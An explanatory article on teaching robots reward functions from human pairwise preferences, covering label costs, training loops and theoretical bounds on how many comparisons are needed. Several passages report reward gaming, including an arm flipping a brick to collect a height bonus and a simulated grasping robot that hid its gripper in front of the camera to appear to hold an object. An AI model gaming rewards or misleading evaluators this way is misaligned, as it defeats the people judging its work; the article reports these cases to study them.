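# Learning Robot Reward Functions from a Limited Number of Human Preferences

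## How a robot learns a reward from comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a robot from a person's choices. The person watches two short stretches of the robot's behaviour and picks the better one. Software fits a reward function to many of these choices, and the robot then practises until its behaviour scores highly under that function. Researchers use the method when people can easily recognise a task's goal but struggle to write it down.

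A robot arm might have to pick up a mug from a kitchen table and stand it on a shelf. Many times a second, the arm's computer reads the current state (joint angles, the position of the mug) and chooses an action, such as a small movement of each joint. The rule it uses to choose is called the policy, and is now usually a neural network. A reward function assigns a number to each combination of state and action. Reinforcement learning changes the policy by trial and error to maximize the total of these numbers over time, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example, in which the robot gains reward for moving the mug closer to where it belongs and loses reward for breaking it.

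### Why a hand-written reward goes wrong

The obvious reward for the mug is 1 when it stands on the shelf and 0 otherwise. This is accurate but very hard to learn from, because an untrained arm moves mostly at random and almost never shelves a mug by accident. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017) reports this problem for a simulated arm that had to stack one Lego brick on another. The arm learned nothing when it was rewarded only for the finished stack. The researchers then added partial rewards: 0.125 for getting the fingers around the brick, 0.25 for raising it at least 3 cm above the table and 1 for the stack, plus terms that grew smoothly as the distances shrank.

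The arm eventually learned to stack, but several versions of the reward failed first. In one, the arm kept hold of the brick, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. In another, it flipped the brick over, because the code measured the brick's position from the wrong point. DeepMind (2020) later described the flipped brick in a post that drew on about 60 similar cases. According to a clarification in the discussion of *Specification gaming*, the LessWrong copy of that post, the arm earned a fixed bonus whenever the brick's bottom face was more than 3 cm up, so turning the brick over was enough to earn it.

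Paying for progress seems safer. Let $\Phi(s)$ measure how far along the task is, and let each step's reward be the increase in $\Phi$. If $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that shrinks later rewards, then the rewards over $T$ steps add up to

$$\gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)+(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}\Phi(s_t).$$

The last term gives the robot a small reward for every step it spends in a nearly finished state. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) concludes from this algebra that the robot has an incentive to get close to the goal quickly and then stall. The strength of this incentive depends on the task. Finishing still adds some reward, but if the arm sometimes drops the mug when letting go, hovering over the shelf can yield more reward.

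Even experts often write reward functions that don't capture what they want. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, and 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They also asked 30 experts to write a reward for a simple grid world in which a simulated creature must drink when thirsty and otherwise eat. In 53% of cases, the best possible behaviour under the expert's reward was not what the expert intended. Booth and colleagues attribute many of these errors to experts rating how good each situation was. The algorithm adds these ratings up over time, so a modest reward for an intermediate step can outweigh the reward for reaching the goal if the robot collects it repeatedly.

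A written reward also tends to specify what the robot should achieve but not how. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lists considerations for setting a table: the arrangement of the cutlery, care with fragile plates, speed, and the comfort of people nearby, such as not pointing a knife at them. In a simulation described in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a robot trained to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's hand-designed reward, yet at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. A language model had written the reward used to train this robot, so automating reward writing does not remove the problem.

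### Why people compare instead of scoring or demonstrating

A person could directly judge only some of the behaviour, because deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, can take hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore used a reward model in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. The person judges a small sample of the behaviour, and the model learns from those judgements to score the rest.

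"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used comparisons because people gave them much more consistently than scores. It is hard to say whether a robot that carries a mug smoothly but sets it down hard deserves a six or a seven, and harder to give the same answer an hour later. On the paper's simulated robot tasks, a reward model fitted to comparisons also did much better than one fitted to the exact total reward of each clip, probably because the totals varied so much in size. On Atari video games, neither kind of data was consistently better.

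The drawback of demonstrations is that someone has to be able to do the task with the robot's body, which is difficult when the robot has many joints and is not shaped like a person. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) also notes that demonstrations are not always feasible and that people have trouble giving reliable numbers.

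OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about work by Christiano and colleagues, describes teaching a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. The robot learned the flip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. The team also spent two hours writing a reward function for the same task, but it produced a less elegant flip.

Comparisons can still be hard to make. Torne and colleagues give the example of a robot that moves toast onto a plate. If it handles the toast with its gripper in one attempt, and uses the spatula properly but drops the toast in the other, neither attempt is obviously better overall.

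### The training loop

Most later work builds on the loop that Christiano and colleagues used. For the mug it goes like this:

1. **The robot acts.** The policy starts out random, so at first the arm mostly waves about over the table. The computer records everything.
2. **Software chooses pairs of segments.** Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds. A thousand clips already make 499,500 possible pairs, far too many to label, so methods set a fixed number of comparisons per round, as *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) explains. Choosing the pairs that should teach the reward model most is known as active query selection. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models side by side and picked the pairs on which the models disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than picking at random.
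3. **A person answers.** The options are the left clip, the right clip, a tie and "can't tell". The software throws away the "can't tell" answers and stores the others as preference labels.
4. **The software refits the reward model** to all the labels so far.
5. **The policy trains on the reward model's numbers**, using an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The arm's behaviour changes, which produces new clips to compare, and the loop starts again.

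Christiano and colleagues ran these steps in parallel, but information flows between them in the same way. Repeating the steps matters because labels from the first hour can't teach the model how to put a mug down if no clip has shown it yet, even though they might teach it that reaching for the mug is better than waving at the ceiling. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all their labels at the start of training, a program playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score any, and played endless rallies.

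### From answers to a reward model

The person judges a whole segment, but the policy needs a number for every moment. The reward model $\hat r$ is a neural network that takes one state and one action and returns one number. Adding these numbers over segment A gives its total, $R_A=\sum_t \hat r(s_t,a_t)$, and likewise for segment B. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the two totals into the chance that the person prefers A:

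$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}$$

Chess ratings rest on a similar idea, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how likely each is to win.

Suppose the gripper closes on the mug's handle in segment A and nudges the mug towards the edge of the table in segment B, and the current reward model gives A a total reward of 2 and B a total of 1. The predicted chance that the person prefers A is then $e^2/(e^2+e^1)\approx7.39/(7.39+2.72)$, or about 73%.

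The software then compares such predictions with the actual answers using the cross-entropy loss, where the sum runs over all labelled pairs and the logarithms are natural:

$$\text{loss}=-\sum\big[\mu_A\log P(A\succ B)+\mu_B\log P(B\succ A)\big]$$

Here $\mu_A=1$ and $\mu_B=0$ if the person chose A, the other way round if the person chose B, and both are 0.5 for a tie. Refitting the reward model means adjusting the network to make this loss smaller. In the example, the possible answers have these effects:

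| Answer | Loss | Effect on the gap $R_A-R_B$ | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 0.31 | widens it | 0.27 |
| B is better | 1.31 | narrows it | 0.73 |
| Tie | 0.81 | narrows it | 0.23 |

Each answer changes the model in proportion to the slope of the loss with respect to the gap, so an answer that contradicts the model changes it nearly three times as much as one that agrees with it. A single label doesn't show which moment in a clip determined the preference. The model infers this from many comparisons, as moments that keep appearing in preferred clips end up with higher rewards.

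The prediction depends only on the gap between the totals. Totals of 102 and 101 also give 73%, so the labels cannot determine the reward's absolute level, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled the model's output to a standard average and spread. Under the plain formula, the chance of a "wrong" answer shrinks towards zero as the gap grows, but people occasionally press the wrong key even when the question is easy. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which lowers the 73% to 71% and keeps every prediction between 5% and 95%.

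### Two budgets: labels and practice

The loop takes far more of the robot's time than the person's. According to OpenAI, the backflip took about 900 labels and less than an hour of a person's attention, but about 70 hours of simulated practice. The simulator ran much faster than real time. A physical robot would need the full 70 hours, and somebody would have to pick it up after each bad landing.

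Researchers use "sample efficiency" to mean needing either few labels or little practice. OpenAI used it for labels, as did Metcalf and colleagues, whose method needed 50 labels on three simulated walking and running tasks to do roughly as well as earlier methods did with 500. But when Torne and colleagues call PPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, "too sample inefficient" for real robots, they mean that it needs too much practice. Clearer terms are "label efficiency" for how well a method does with a given number of labels and "interaction efficiency" for how well it does with a given amount of practice. A method can be good at one and bad at the other, and a fast simulator makes poor interaction efficiency easy to overlook.

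### Scripted teachers and normalised return

Comparing methods properly takes many training runs, and real people are too slow to label the comparisons for all of them. Researchers often use a scripted teacher instead, a program that has access to the task's true reward function, adds up the reward in each segment and picks the segment with the higher total. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark built around such programs. Because a flawless teacher is unrealistic, it also includes teachers with human-like faults, such as one that gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and one that gives more weight to the end of a segment.

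A scripted teacher needs a true reward that somebody has already written down, so the tests cover tasks that did not strictly need the method. Its labels also differ from human ones. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) reports that one of the methods it compared did much worse with scripted labels than with human labels, and warns against treating the two as interchangeable.

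A known true reward does allow a simple measure of success, the normalised return:

$$\text{normalised return}=\frac{\text{true reward earned by the policy trained on the learned reward}}{\text{true reward earned by the policy trained on the true reward}}$$

If the two policies earn 800 and 1,000 points, the normalised return is 0.8. It can exceed 1, because the policy in the denominator may not be the best possible and a learned reward is sometimes easier to learn from. Lee and colleagues instead use the success rate for tasks in which a robot handles objects. Metcalf and colleagues average the ratio over all of training, so a method that learns quickly scores higher than a slow one that ends up equally good. Their figures are not directly comparable with figures for finished policies.

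### How the method reached deep reinforcement learning

Learning from preferences predates 2017. Riad Akrour and colleagues had built the same basic loop by 2012, the year Aaron Wilson and colleagues published a method that compared short segments. But these systems handled small problems and relied on hand-coded features, and Wilson's group used simulated answers.

Christiano and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, replaced the hand-coded features with neural networks and moved to simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom. Because the clips were short, contractors took only three to five seconds on average to answer. The team collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group had, using less than ten times as much human time.

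On eight simulated robotics tasks, policies trained with 700 human labels performed nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward. With 1,400 labels from a scripted teacher, they performed slightly better than policies trained on the true reward. Human labels ranged from half as useful as scripted ones to equally useful, depending on the task, except on a four-legged robot called Ant. Human labels worked better there, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The evidence from human labels is limited, because each task had only one training run and one of the researchers supplied the labels for two of the eight tasks. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, which used 5,500 human labels each.

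Another problem arose in a grasping task, where the robot learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. More labels of the same kind would not have solved this. The researchers fixed it by adding lines to the picture that helped people judge depth. Like every other robot in the 2017 experiments, this one was simulated, so its hours of practice required only computing time.

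## Why few labels are said to be necessary

Christiano and colleagues wanted to take up little of people's time. Some later researchers go further and argue that a robot can learn its user's wishes in practice only if it needs few labels. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that label efficiency of the kind they achieved is "necessary for learning reward functions aligned with user preferences in practical robotic settings". They argue in their introduction that robots in the real world need to adapt to people quickly and that many earlier methods require an impractical number of labels. They don't say what number would be practical, and all their labels came from scripted teachers rather than people.

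In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) say it is unreasonable to expect thousands of answers from anyone, but that about a hundred is not too daunting. Their main example of asking too much is PEBBLE, a 2021 method that much later work builds on. PEBBLE needed 25,000 labels to teach a simulated arm to open a drawer.

More recent work repeats the claim. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes questioning people often as a bottleneck for experiments on real robots. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) reports a user study in which people's preferences varied with context, and takes this as further evidence that robots must learn from few labels to be widely deployed.

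### The premises

These papers mostly state the conclusion and leave the argument implicit. Pieced together from what they do say, it has four premises:

1. Only the user knows what the user wants. *CRED* (2026), for example, argues that developers cannot define suitable behaviour in advance for every situation, and that users' preferences vary widely.
2. Each label takes some of the user's time and teaches the robot only a little. Bıyık, in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, warns that a robot may therefore need more comparisons than demonstrations, and that many rounds of questions are impractical for non-experts.
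3. The robot has to adapt while the user is still willing to help.
4. The cost recurs with every new task and every new user.

If all four are true, one person has to be able to provide all the labels for a task in the time they will spend on it. The argument doesn't include an estimate of that time, so we can't tell from it whether 50, 500 or 5,000 labels is few enough.

### What labels cost

Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels take about five hours, or 3.6 seconds each, and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. But their clips lasted only one to two seconds, and judging a whole task requires watching for longer. They found that people needed a while just to understand what a very short clip showed, and that for longer clips, judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length.

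*FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024) timed people as they compared full videos of a simulated arm moving a can from a table to a bin. In a preliminary study, 12 people averaged 15.4 minutes for 36 pairs, or about 26 seconds per pair. In the main study, 21 people using an ordinary two-video interface averaged 22.5 minutes for 115 pairs, or about 12 seconds per pair. The videos in the main study lasted at most eight seconds, the timing excluded loading, and people got faster with practice, which may explain part of the difference.

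Multiplying these rates by some typical numbers of labels gives the following totals:

| Labels | Clips of 1–2 seconds (3.6 s per label) | Full videos, faster rate (12 s) | Full videos, slower rate (26 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 minutes | 10 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 100 | 6 minutes | 20 minutes | 43 minutes |
| 500 | 30 minutes | 1.7 hours | 3.6 hours |
| 2,500 | 2.5 hours | 8.3 hours | 18 hours |
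| 25,000 | 25 hours | 83 hours | 181 hours |

Metcalf and colleagues cut the number of labels from 500 to 50, which would save a user 27 minutes at the fastest labeling rate and more than three hours at the slowest. The 25,000 labels that PEBBLE used for a drawer task would take a person about three working days at the fastest rate and more than four 40-hour weeks at the slowest.

The actual time can be longer, because the robot has to practise between batches of questions. Hejna and Sadigh had one person train four policies at once, so that there was usually something to label. Depending on the task, the person answered or skipped between 144 and 400 questions, which took between 22 minutes and an hour. That is 9 to 11 seconds per question, even though the clips were short and the person already knew the tasks well.

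Longer tasks take longer to judge. *Grana* (2026) reports that, for long videos of robots handling objects, marking where each subtask began and ended took 1.1 minutes per minute of video, and scoring progress directly took 2.6. Neither task involved comparing videos, but a comparison requires somebody to watch two of them. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), 25 people designed signals for a robot, and each query took them 27 seconds on average.

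Labeling is also dull. One participant in Lyu and colleagues' preliminary study called it "incredibly tedious", and many kept asking how many pairs were left. In the main study, people using the ordinary interface gave the same answer to a repeated pair only 79% of the time. Fatigue may be one cause of the inconsistency, although the study didn't separate it from others, such as pairs that were hard to tell apart. If it is, a user's later labels are less reliable than the earlier ones, and the table understates the burden of collecting many labels.

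### Does the labeller have to be the user?

A labeling cost of $36 is very little for a company. Christiano and colleagues spent about $25 on computing to train a program on one Atari game. Because labels already cost about as much as computing, they wrote that further savings in labels were bringing diminishing returns. Even 25,000 labels at 26 seconds each would cost only about $1,300 at the same wage.

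Ten contractors could also share five hours of labelling and finish in half an hour, although they may not all judge the same way. Christiano and colleagues suspected that such inconsistency was one reason human labels sometimes did worse than scripted ones on Atari.

Five hours is a long time for a new owner of a household robot to spend teaching it one chore. Whether a paid stranger can do this instead depends on what the labels are about. Contractors hired by Christiano and colleagues taught simulated robots to walk and run after reading a one- or two-sentence description of each task. Most people would also agree that a robot shouldn't drop a mug. But a stranger doesn't know which shelf the mug belongs on, or how fast the arm can move near the owner before they feel uneasy.

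The premise that only the user knows what the robot should do is true of personal preferences but mostly false of basic competence. If a robot starts from random movements, most of the labels probably go toward teaching it basic competence.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) raise a different drawback of paid labelling in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*. They repeat a warning from research on language models that a small group of annotators can end up deciding what everyone else's system is aligned to.

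### Labels that don't have to be collected again

A company could teach basic competence once and copy the reward model to every robot it sells. It would then need new labels only for whatever differs between users.

Hejna and Sadigh's method is similar. They trained a reward model on ten earlier tasks before asking people for preferences on a new one. This training took 1.5 million labels, all generated by a program. A person would have needed 1,500 hours to provide them at 3.6 seconds per label.

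*Residual Reward Models* starts from a reward function someone has already written and uses preference labels only to learn a correction to it. Other researchers pretrain reward models on large robot datasets, and Kim and colleagues pool the labels of users with similar preferences.

In each case the user gives few labels, but a method may also use a great deal of other information to learn the reward. The four premises justify limiting only the information the user provides, not the total, so learning a task from scratch with 50 labels is only one way to reduce the user's work.

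Bıyık points out that people's preferences change over time, so the same user may have to answer questions about the same task again. Labels may not be the only thing that makes personalised robots expensive. US regulators class powered leg exoskeletons for medical use as devices that require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. Kim and colleagues argue that validating a separate policy for each user would be a heavy burden, and this would remain true even if labels were free.

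### How long a user will wait

Neither Metcalf and colleagues nor Hejna and Sadigh measured how long a robot's owner would keep answering questions, and user studies give only a rough idea. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) asked each participant ten questions for each of two tasks. Participants in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* answered about 15 questions on average and received a $20 gift card for taking part. Researchers set up the sessions in both studies, and an owner whose robot keeps dropping things might give up sooner or continue for much longer.

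Needing few labels also doesn't guarantee that a robot adapts quickly. When Hejna and Sadigh's user taught a simulated arm to close a window, the user was asked for 64 labels per policy in batches of eight, and the arm practised for 10,000 steps between batches. A simulator runs those steps quickly, but with a physical arm the user might have to come back eight times. Practice can also take far longer than labelling, as it did for the backflip, so interaction efficiency can matter more than label efficiency to a user waiting for a robot to improve.

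Asking all the questions in one sitting, about behaviour the robot has already recorded, would avoid the repeated visits. Kim and colleagues prefer this approach, partly because a robot that is still learning may do something unsafe near its user. But it has the same problem as in Pong, where labels collected at the start didn't cover behaviour that appeared later.

The number of labels is also a poor measure of how long the robot has to run. Lyu and colleagues drew 435 different pairs from 30 recorded attempts, so a robot doesn't have to produce two new behaviours for every question. Halving the number of labels might save a person hours of work while barely reducing the robot's running time.

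### Three readings of "necessary"

Metcalf and colleagues' conclusion could mean that a robot must manage with few labels when it learns one person's wishes from that person alone. This is the best-supported reading, because nobody is likely to spend 25 hours or more teaching a robot to open a drawer.

The limit is still vague, but experience with paid or professional labellers suggests it is well below the tens of thousands. Torne and colleagues asked people to compare robot attempts on several criteria at once, and collected 239 to 325 pairs for each task on a real arm. For folding shorts they used ten criteria, so they would have needed about 2,390 ordinary one-answer comparisons to get the same number of labels. They stopped at 1,336 comparisons because collecting the rest "would have been prohibitively costly". Asking for several judgements per viewing made each label about 1.85 times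 faster to collect, so two studies with the same number of labels can require quite different amounts of work from a person.

On this reading, Metcalf and colleagues' method isn't yet practical for handling objects. Their main results on such tasks use 2,500 and 10,000 labels. Giving 2,500 labels would take a user between 2.5 and 18 hours. With that many, the more reliable version of the method had a normalised return below 0.5 on both tasks. They acknowledge that complex tasks still need a relatively large number of labels.

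The evidence doesn't support another reading of the conclusion, that robots trained from preferences can be deployed only if few labels are enough. A warehouse operator with a hundred identical arms could pay for 25,000 labels once and use the reward model on all of them. Needing fewer labels would save the operator money, but the project would be possible without it.

Finally, a result such as matching earlier methods with 50 labels instead of 500 doesn't show that few labels are enough to make a robot do what the user wants. Metcalf and colleagues don't claim that it does, but a reader could easily infer it. With 50 labels, the better version of their method on each walking or running task had a normalised return of only 0.65 to 0.70. The labels also came from a script that followed a given reward function, so the experiment couldn't reveal any user wishes that labels fail to convey.

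Large numbers of labels may not be sufficient either. Torne and colleagues trained two sets of policies for real robot arms on ordinary one-answer comparisons, with three to six times as many labels for one set as for the other. Average success over four tasks was 33% with fewer labels and 34% with more. When people judged the attempts on separate criteria, such as speed or the quality of a fold, average success rose to 75%.

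## What theory says about how many comparisons are needed

The argument for few labels doesn't include a number, but we can get a minimum from information theory. Suppose what the user wants from the mug-carrying arm comes down to four weights: how much they care about speed, smooth movement, distance from people and a gentle landing. If each weight is a whole number from 1 to 10, there are 10,000 candidate reward functions, and the labels have to single out one.

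A yes-or-no answer isn't guaranteed to rule out more than half of the remaining candidates. Thirteen answers can distinguish at most $2^{13}=8{,}192$ candidates and fourteen can distinguish up to 16,384, so the robot needs at least 14. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) uses the general rule that a comparison provides at most one bit of information, so picking out one of $N$ possibilities takes at least $\log_2 N$ comparisons.

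Mistakes raise the minimum. If one answer in ten is wrong at random, each answer carries only

$$1+0.1\log_2 0.1+0.9\log_2 0.9\approx 0.53\text{ bits}.$$

Identifying one of 10,000 candidates takes $\log_2 10{,}000\approx13.3$ bits, or about 25 answers at roughly 0.53 bits each. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) also divides the bits needed by the bits per answer to find how many noisy answers it takes to locate an item in an ordered list.

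Even at 26 seconds per label, the slowest rate in Lyu and colleagues' studies, 25 labels take about 11 minutes. Information theory therefore doesn't rule out learning a simple reward from very few labels. But the theoretical minimum assumes that every question splits the remaining candidates evenly, and such questions may not exist.

Jamieson and Nowak studied how many comparisons are needed to rank a set of items. They assume that each item has a known position in a space of $d$ features and that the person prefers items closer to some unknown ideal point. Their counting formula gives about 19 billion possible rankings of 100 robot behaviours with three features, so finding the right one takes at least 35 error-free answers. Their method skips any question whose answer follows from earlier ones, and on average it needs a number of comparisons proportional to $d\log n$ to rank $n$ items.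 If the software picks pairs at random, it needs at least about 3,900 of the 4,950 possible pairs of the 100 behaviours for an even chance of determining the whole ranking.

This example exaggerates how many questions a robot would save through careful questioning, because the robot needs one good behaviour rather than a perfect ranking of 100. For some arrangements of items with two or more features, even careful questioning can take at least $n-1$ questions, or 99 in this example.

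### How quickly the error shrinks

Real preferences don't come in ten levels, so no finite number of answers determines the weights exactly. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out how close an estimate gets. They assume a linear reward, meaning a weighted sum of $d$ known features, and people who answer as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. If the software fits the weights with the usual cross-entropy loss, and the comparisons cover every feature to some extent, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

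$$\text{error}\le \frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of comparisons and $C$ is an unspecified constant. The error is the typical (root-mean-square) mistake in the predicted reward gap across the pairs the person compared. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons.

Here $\gamma$ equals $1/(2+e^{M}+e^{-M})$, where $M$ is a limit on the size of the reward, and is not the discount factor. If $M$ rises from 1 to 5, the number of labels that guarantees a given error grows about 870-fold. When one behaviour is far better than the other, almost everyone chooses it, so we learn little from the answer about how much better it is.

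*Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds the same exponential growth when people compare whole runs, and avoids it by having them compare single actions. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) presents an algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in language models that avoids the growth by choosing comparisons differently. The growth is therefore partly due to the design of earlier algorithms rather than inherent in learning from comparisons.

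A reward model can fit the compared pairs closely and still produce a bad policy. If a thousand comparisons show the arm reaching for the mug and none shows it letting go, they barely constrain the reward's weight on a gentle landing. Training a policy on the fitted reward then favors behavior that the model overrates. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four actions in which such a policy is, on average, at least 0.1 worse than the best one, however many comparisons are used to fit the reward.

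The proposed remedy is pessimism. The software keeps every set of weights that fits the labels reasonably well, scores each policy using the set least favourable to it, and picks the policy with the highest score. In the four-action problem, the shortfall then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. More generally, it is at most about $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$, leaving out $\gamma$, where $\Lambda$ is large if the compared behaviours provide little information about what the best policy does. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor across all problems with the same $\Lambda$. Doubling $\Lambda$ quadruples the number of labels needed for the same bound.

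So the labels need to cover good behaviour, though not every possible behaviour. This is another reason to keep asking questions as the robot improves.

### Choosing questions in batches

A robot can look for the comparisons it lacks, but finding the most informative behaviour is hard. Many methods with guarantees search for the policy whose outcome is most uncertain, or for the one that might turn out best. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this search is computationally intractable even in small, fully known environments. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, find that optimistic methods, which search for the policy that might turn out best, also tend to collect comparisons that don't settle the most important reward differences.

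Schlaginhaufen and colleagues replace the search with randomness. Each round of their basic algorithm has four steps:

1. Fit the reward weights to the labels so far.
2. Draw random weights near the estimate, varying them most where the comparisons have provided least information.
3. Train a policy on the reward with those random weights.
4. Run the new policy and the previous one, and ask which run was better.

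Their guarantee bounds regret, the total reward the robot loses over $T$ rounds by not yet using the best policy. Up to constants and logarithms, regret is at most $\sqrt{\kappa d^3T}$, where $\kappa$ corresponds to $1/\gamma$ above. Quadrupling the number of rounds doubles this bound, so the bound on average loss per round halves. A variant that only explores finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best after about $\kappa d^3/\varepsilon^2$ rounds.

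This formula helps show what makes a problem harder. For example, doubling the number of features multiplies the rounds by eight. But the formula is no use for forecasting how many rounds are needed. With four features, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\kappa$ at its lowest possible value of 4, it gives 25,600 rounds before constants and logarithms.

The basic algorithm would also be tiresome to use, because it trains a policy after each question before asking the next. An improved version collects pairs of runs and asks about them in batches. It asks once the pairs contain a set amount of new information, such as enough to double the determinant of a matrix built from the feature differences, a standard measure of information. The number of batches grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. With four features, and runs whose summed feature vectors have length at most 1, the theorem's upper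 bound is about 32 batches in 1,000 rounds and 45 in 10,000. Several annotators can work on a batch at once, or one user can answer it in a single sitting.

Within a batch, the software repeatedly picks the pair that would add the most information, a technique from experimental design. It stops once the chosen pairs are as informative as asking about every pair once. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this saves labels. In the worst case, any method with regret of order $\sqrt T$ needs a number of labels proportional to $T$.

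The evidence that experimental design reduces the number of labels needed comes from an experiment in which a simulated cart had to balance a pole. Each run had 30 rounds with five pairs of trajectories per round, so the basic algorithm used at most 150 labels. All versions did about as well as training on the true reward, and the version with experimental design needed the fewest labels. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only simple control with synthetic answers, and that the Bradley–Terry model may not capture how real people answer.

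### What no number of answers can reveal

Even unlimited comparisons leave some uncertainty about the reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies which changes to a reward function leave every answer the same. It assumes infinite data and a correct model of how people answer, so real data can only be less informative.

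Potential shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for each step, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $s$ and $s'$ are the current and next states, and $\Phi$ assigns a score to each state. If people compare whole runs from the robot's usual starting states, and $\Phi$ is the same for all of those states, the added terms cancel over a long run except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for every run. The gap in total reward between any two runs therefore stays the same, and so do people's answers. Potential shaping also leaves the best policy unchanged, so it is harmless while the robot keeps the same task and discount factor.

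If engineers fit the reward with a discount factor of 0.99 and later train a policy with 0.98, the $\Phi$ terms no longer cancel. An extra reward of $0.01\,\Phi(s')$ remains at every step, and the labels do not limit the size of $\Phi$. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a similar result for rewards inferred from a person's behaviour, where even a small change in the discount factor removes any guarantee that the learned reward still works.

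Comparisons also provide no information about events that can't happen during training. If a simulated mug never breaks, the learned reward for breaking one could be any number, which matters once the arm picks up a real mug. Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for some other sources of data, including many kinds of demonstration. With these sources, the learned reward can be essentially arbitrary wherever a new environment responds differently to the robot's actions. The proof requires the reward to depend on the next state, so it doesn't directly cover reward models that use only the current state and action.

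In principle, comparing clips of every length from every possible state would reveal the whole reward, except for impossible events. This includes comparing a single movement with an empty clip, but people usually compare clips of equal length, which doesn't reveal the reward's absolute level. That level matters if the task ends when the mug is on the shelf, because a bonus at every step can make the robot delay, and a large enough penalty can make it rush.

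Perfectly consistent answers can reveal less about a reward function than noisy ones. Suppose a robot arm gets a reward of 10 for shelving a mug, 0 for leaving it on the table and −50 for breaking it. A lift that succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise breaks the mug has an average reward of $0.9\times10-0.1\times50=4$, so the arm should try it. If the reward for a broken mug is −200, the average falls to −11 and the arm should leave the mug alone. A person who always picks the better outcome gives the same answers in both cases. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the size of the gap between two rewards can be estimated from how often people pick the worse outcome. But with a gap of 50, as between the broken mug and the mug on the table, the chance of that mistake is about 2 in $10^{22}$, so no realistic number of labels would distinguish −50 from −200.

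### What the bounds leave out

Zhu et al. and Schlaginhaufen et al. both assume that the software starts with the right features. If landing force is not among them, no choice of weights can make the arm set the mug down gently. A neural network trained from scratch has to learn its features as well as their weights, so results for a handful of known features are a poor guide to how many labels it needs. They apply better when earlier training has supplied good features.

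The bounds also depend on people answering as the model assumes. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, considers people who overlook differences they would care about if they noticed them. A 50–50 split may then mean that two behaviours are equally good, or that nobody noticed a flaw in one of them. If answers depend on $\beta\delta$, where $\delta$ is the gap between the behaviours and $\beta$ is an attention factor, the number of labels needed to tell which behaviour is better grows as $1/(\beta^2\delta^2)$. For a gap of 1 and at most a 5% chance of error, Xing's bound requires at least 4 labels at $\beta=1$ and at least 82 at $\beta=0.2$.

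Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. In one of Xing's examples, A is better than B and B is better than C. Suppose 60% of people choose A over B, 60% choose A over C, and 88% choose B over C because that difference is easy to see. The majority is right about each pair. But a Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices places B far above C to match the 88% and A close to C to match the 60%, so B ends up above A. More labels of the same kind won't correct this.

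*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, regret grows at least in proportion to the answers' total departure from the assumed model. Collecting several independent labels for each pair reduces the loss from random errors but does not remove this limit.

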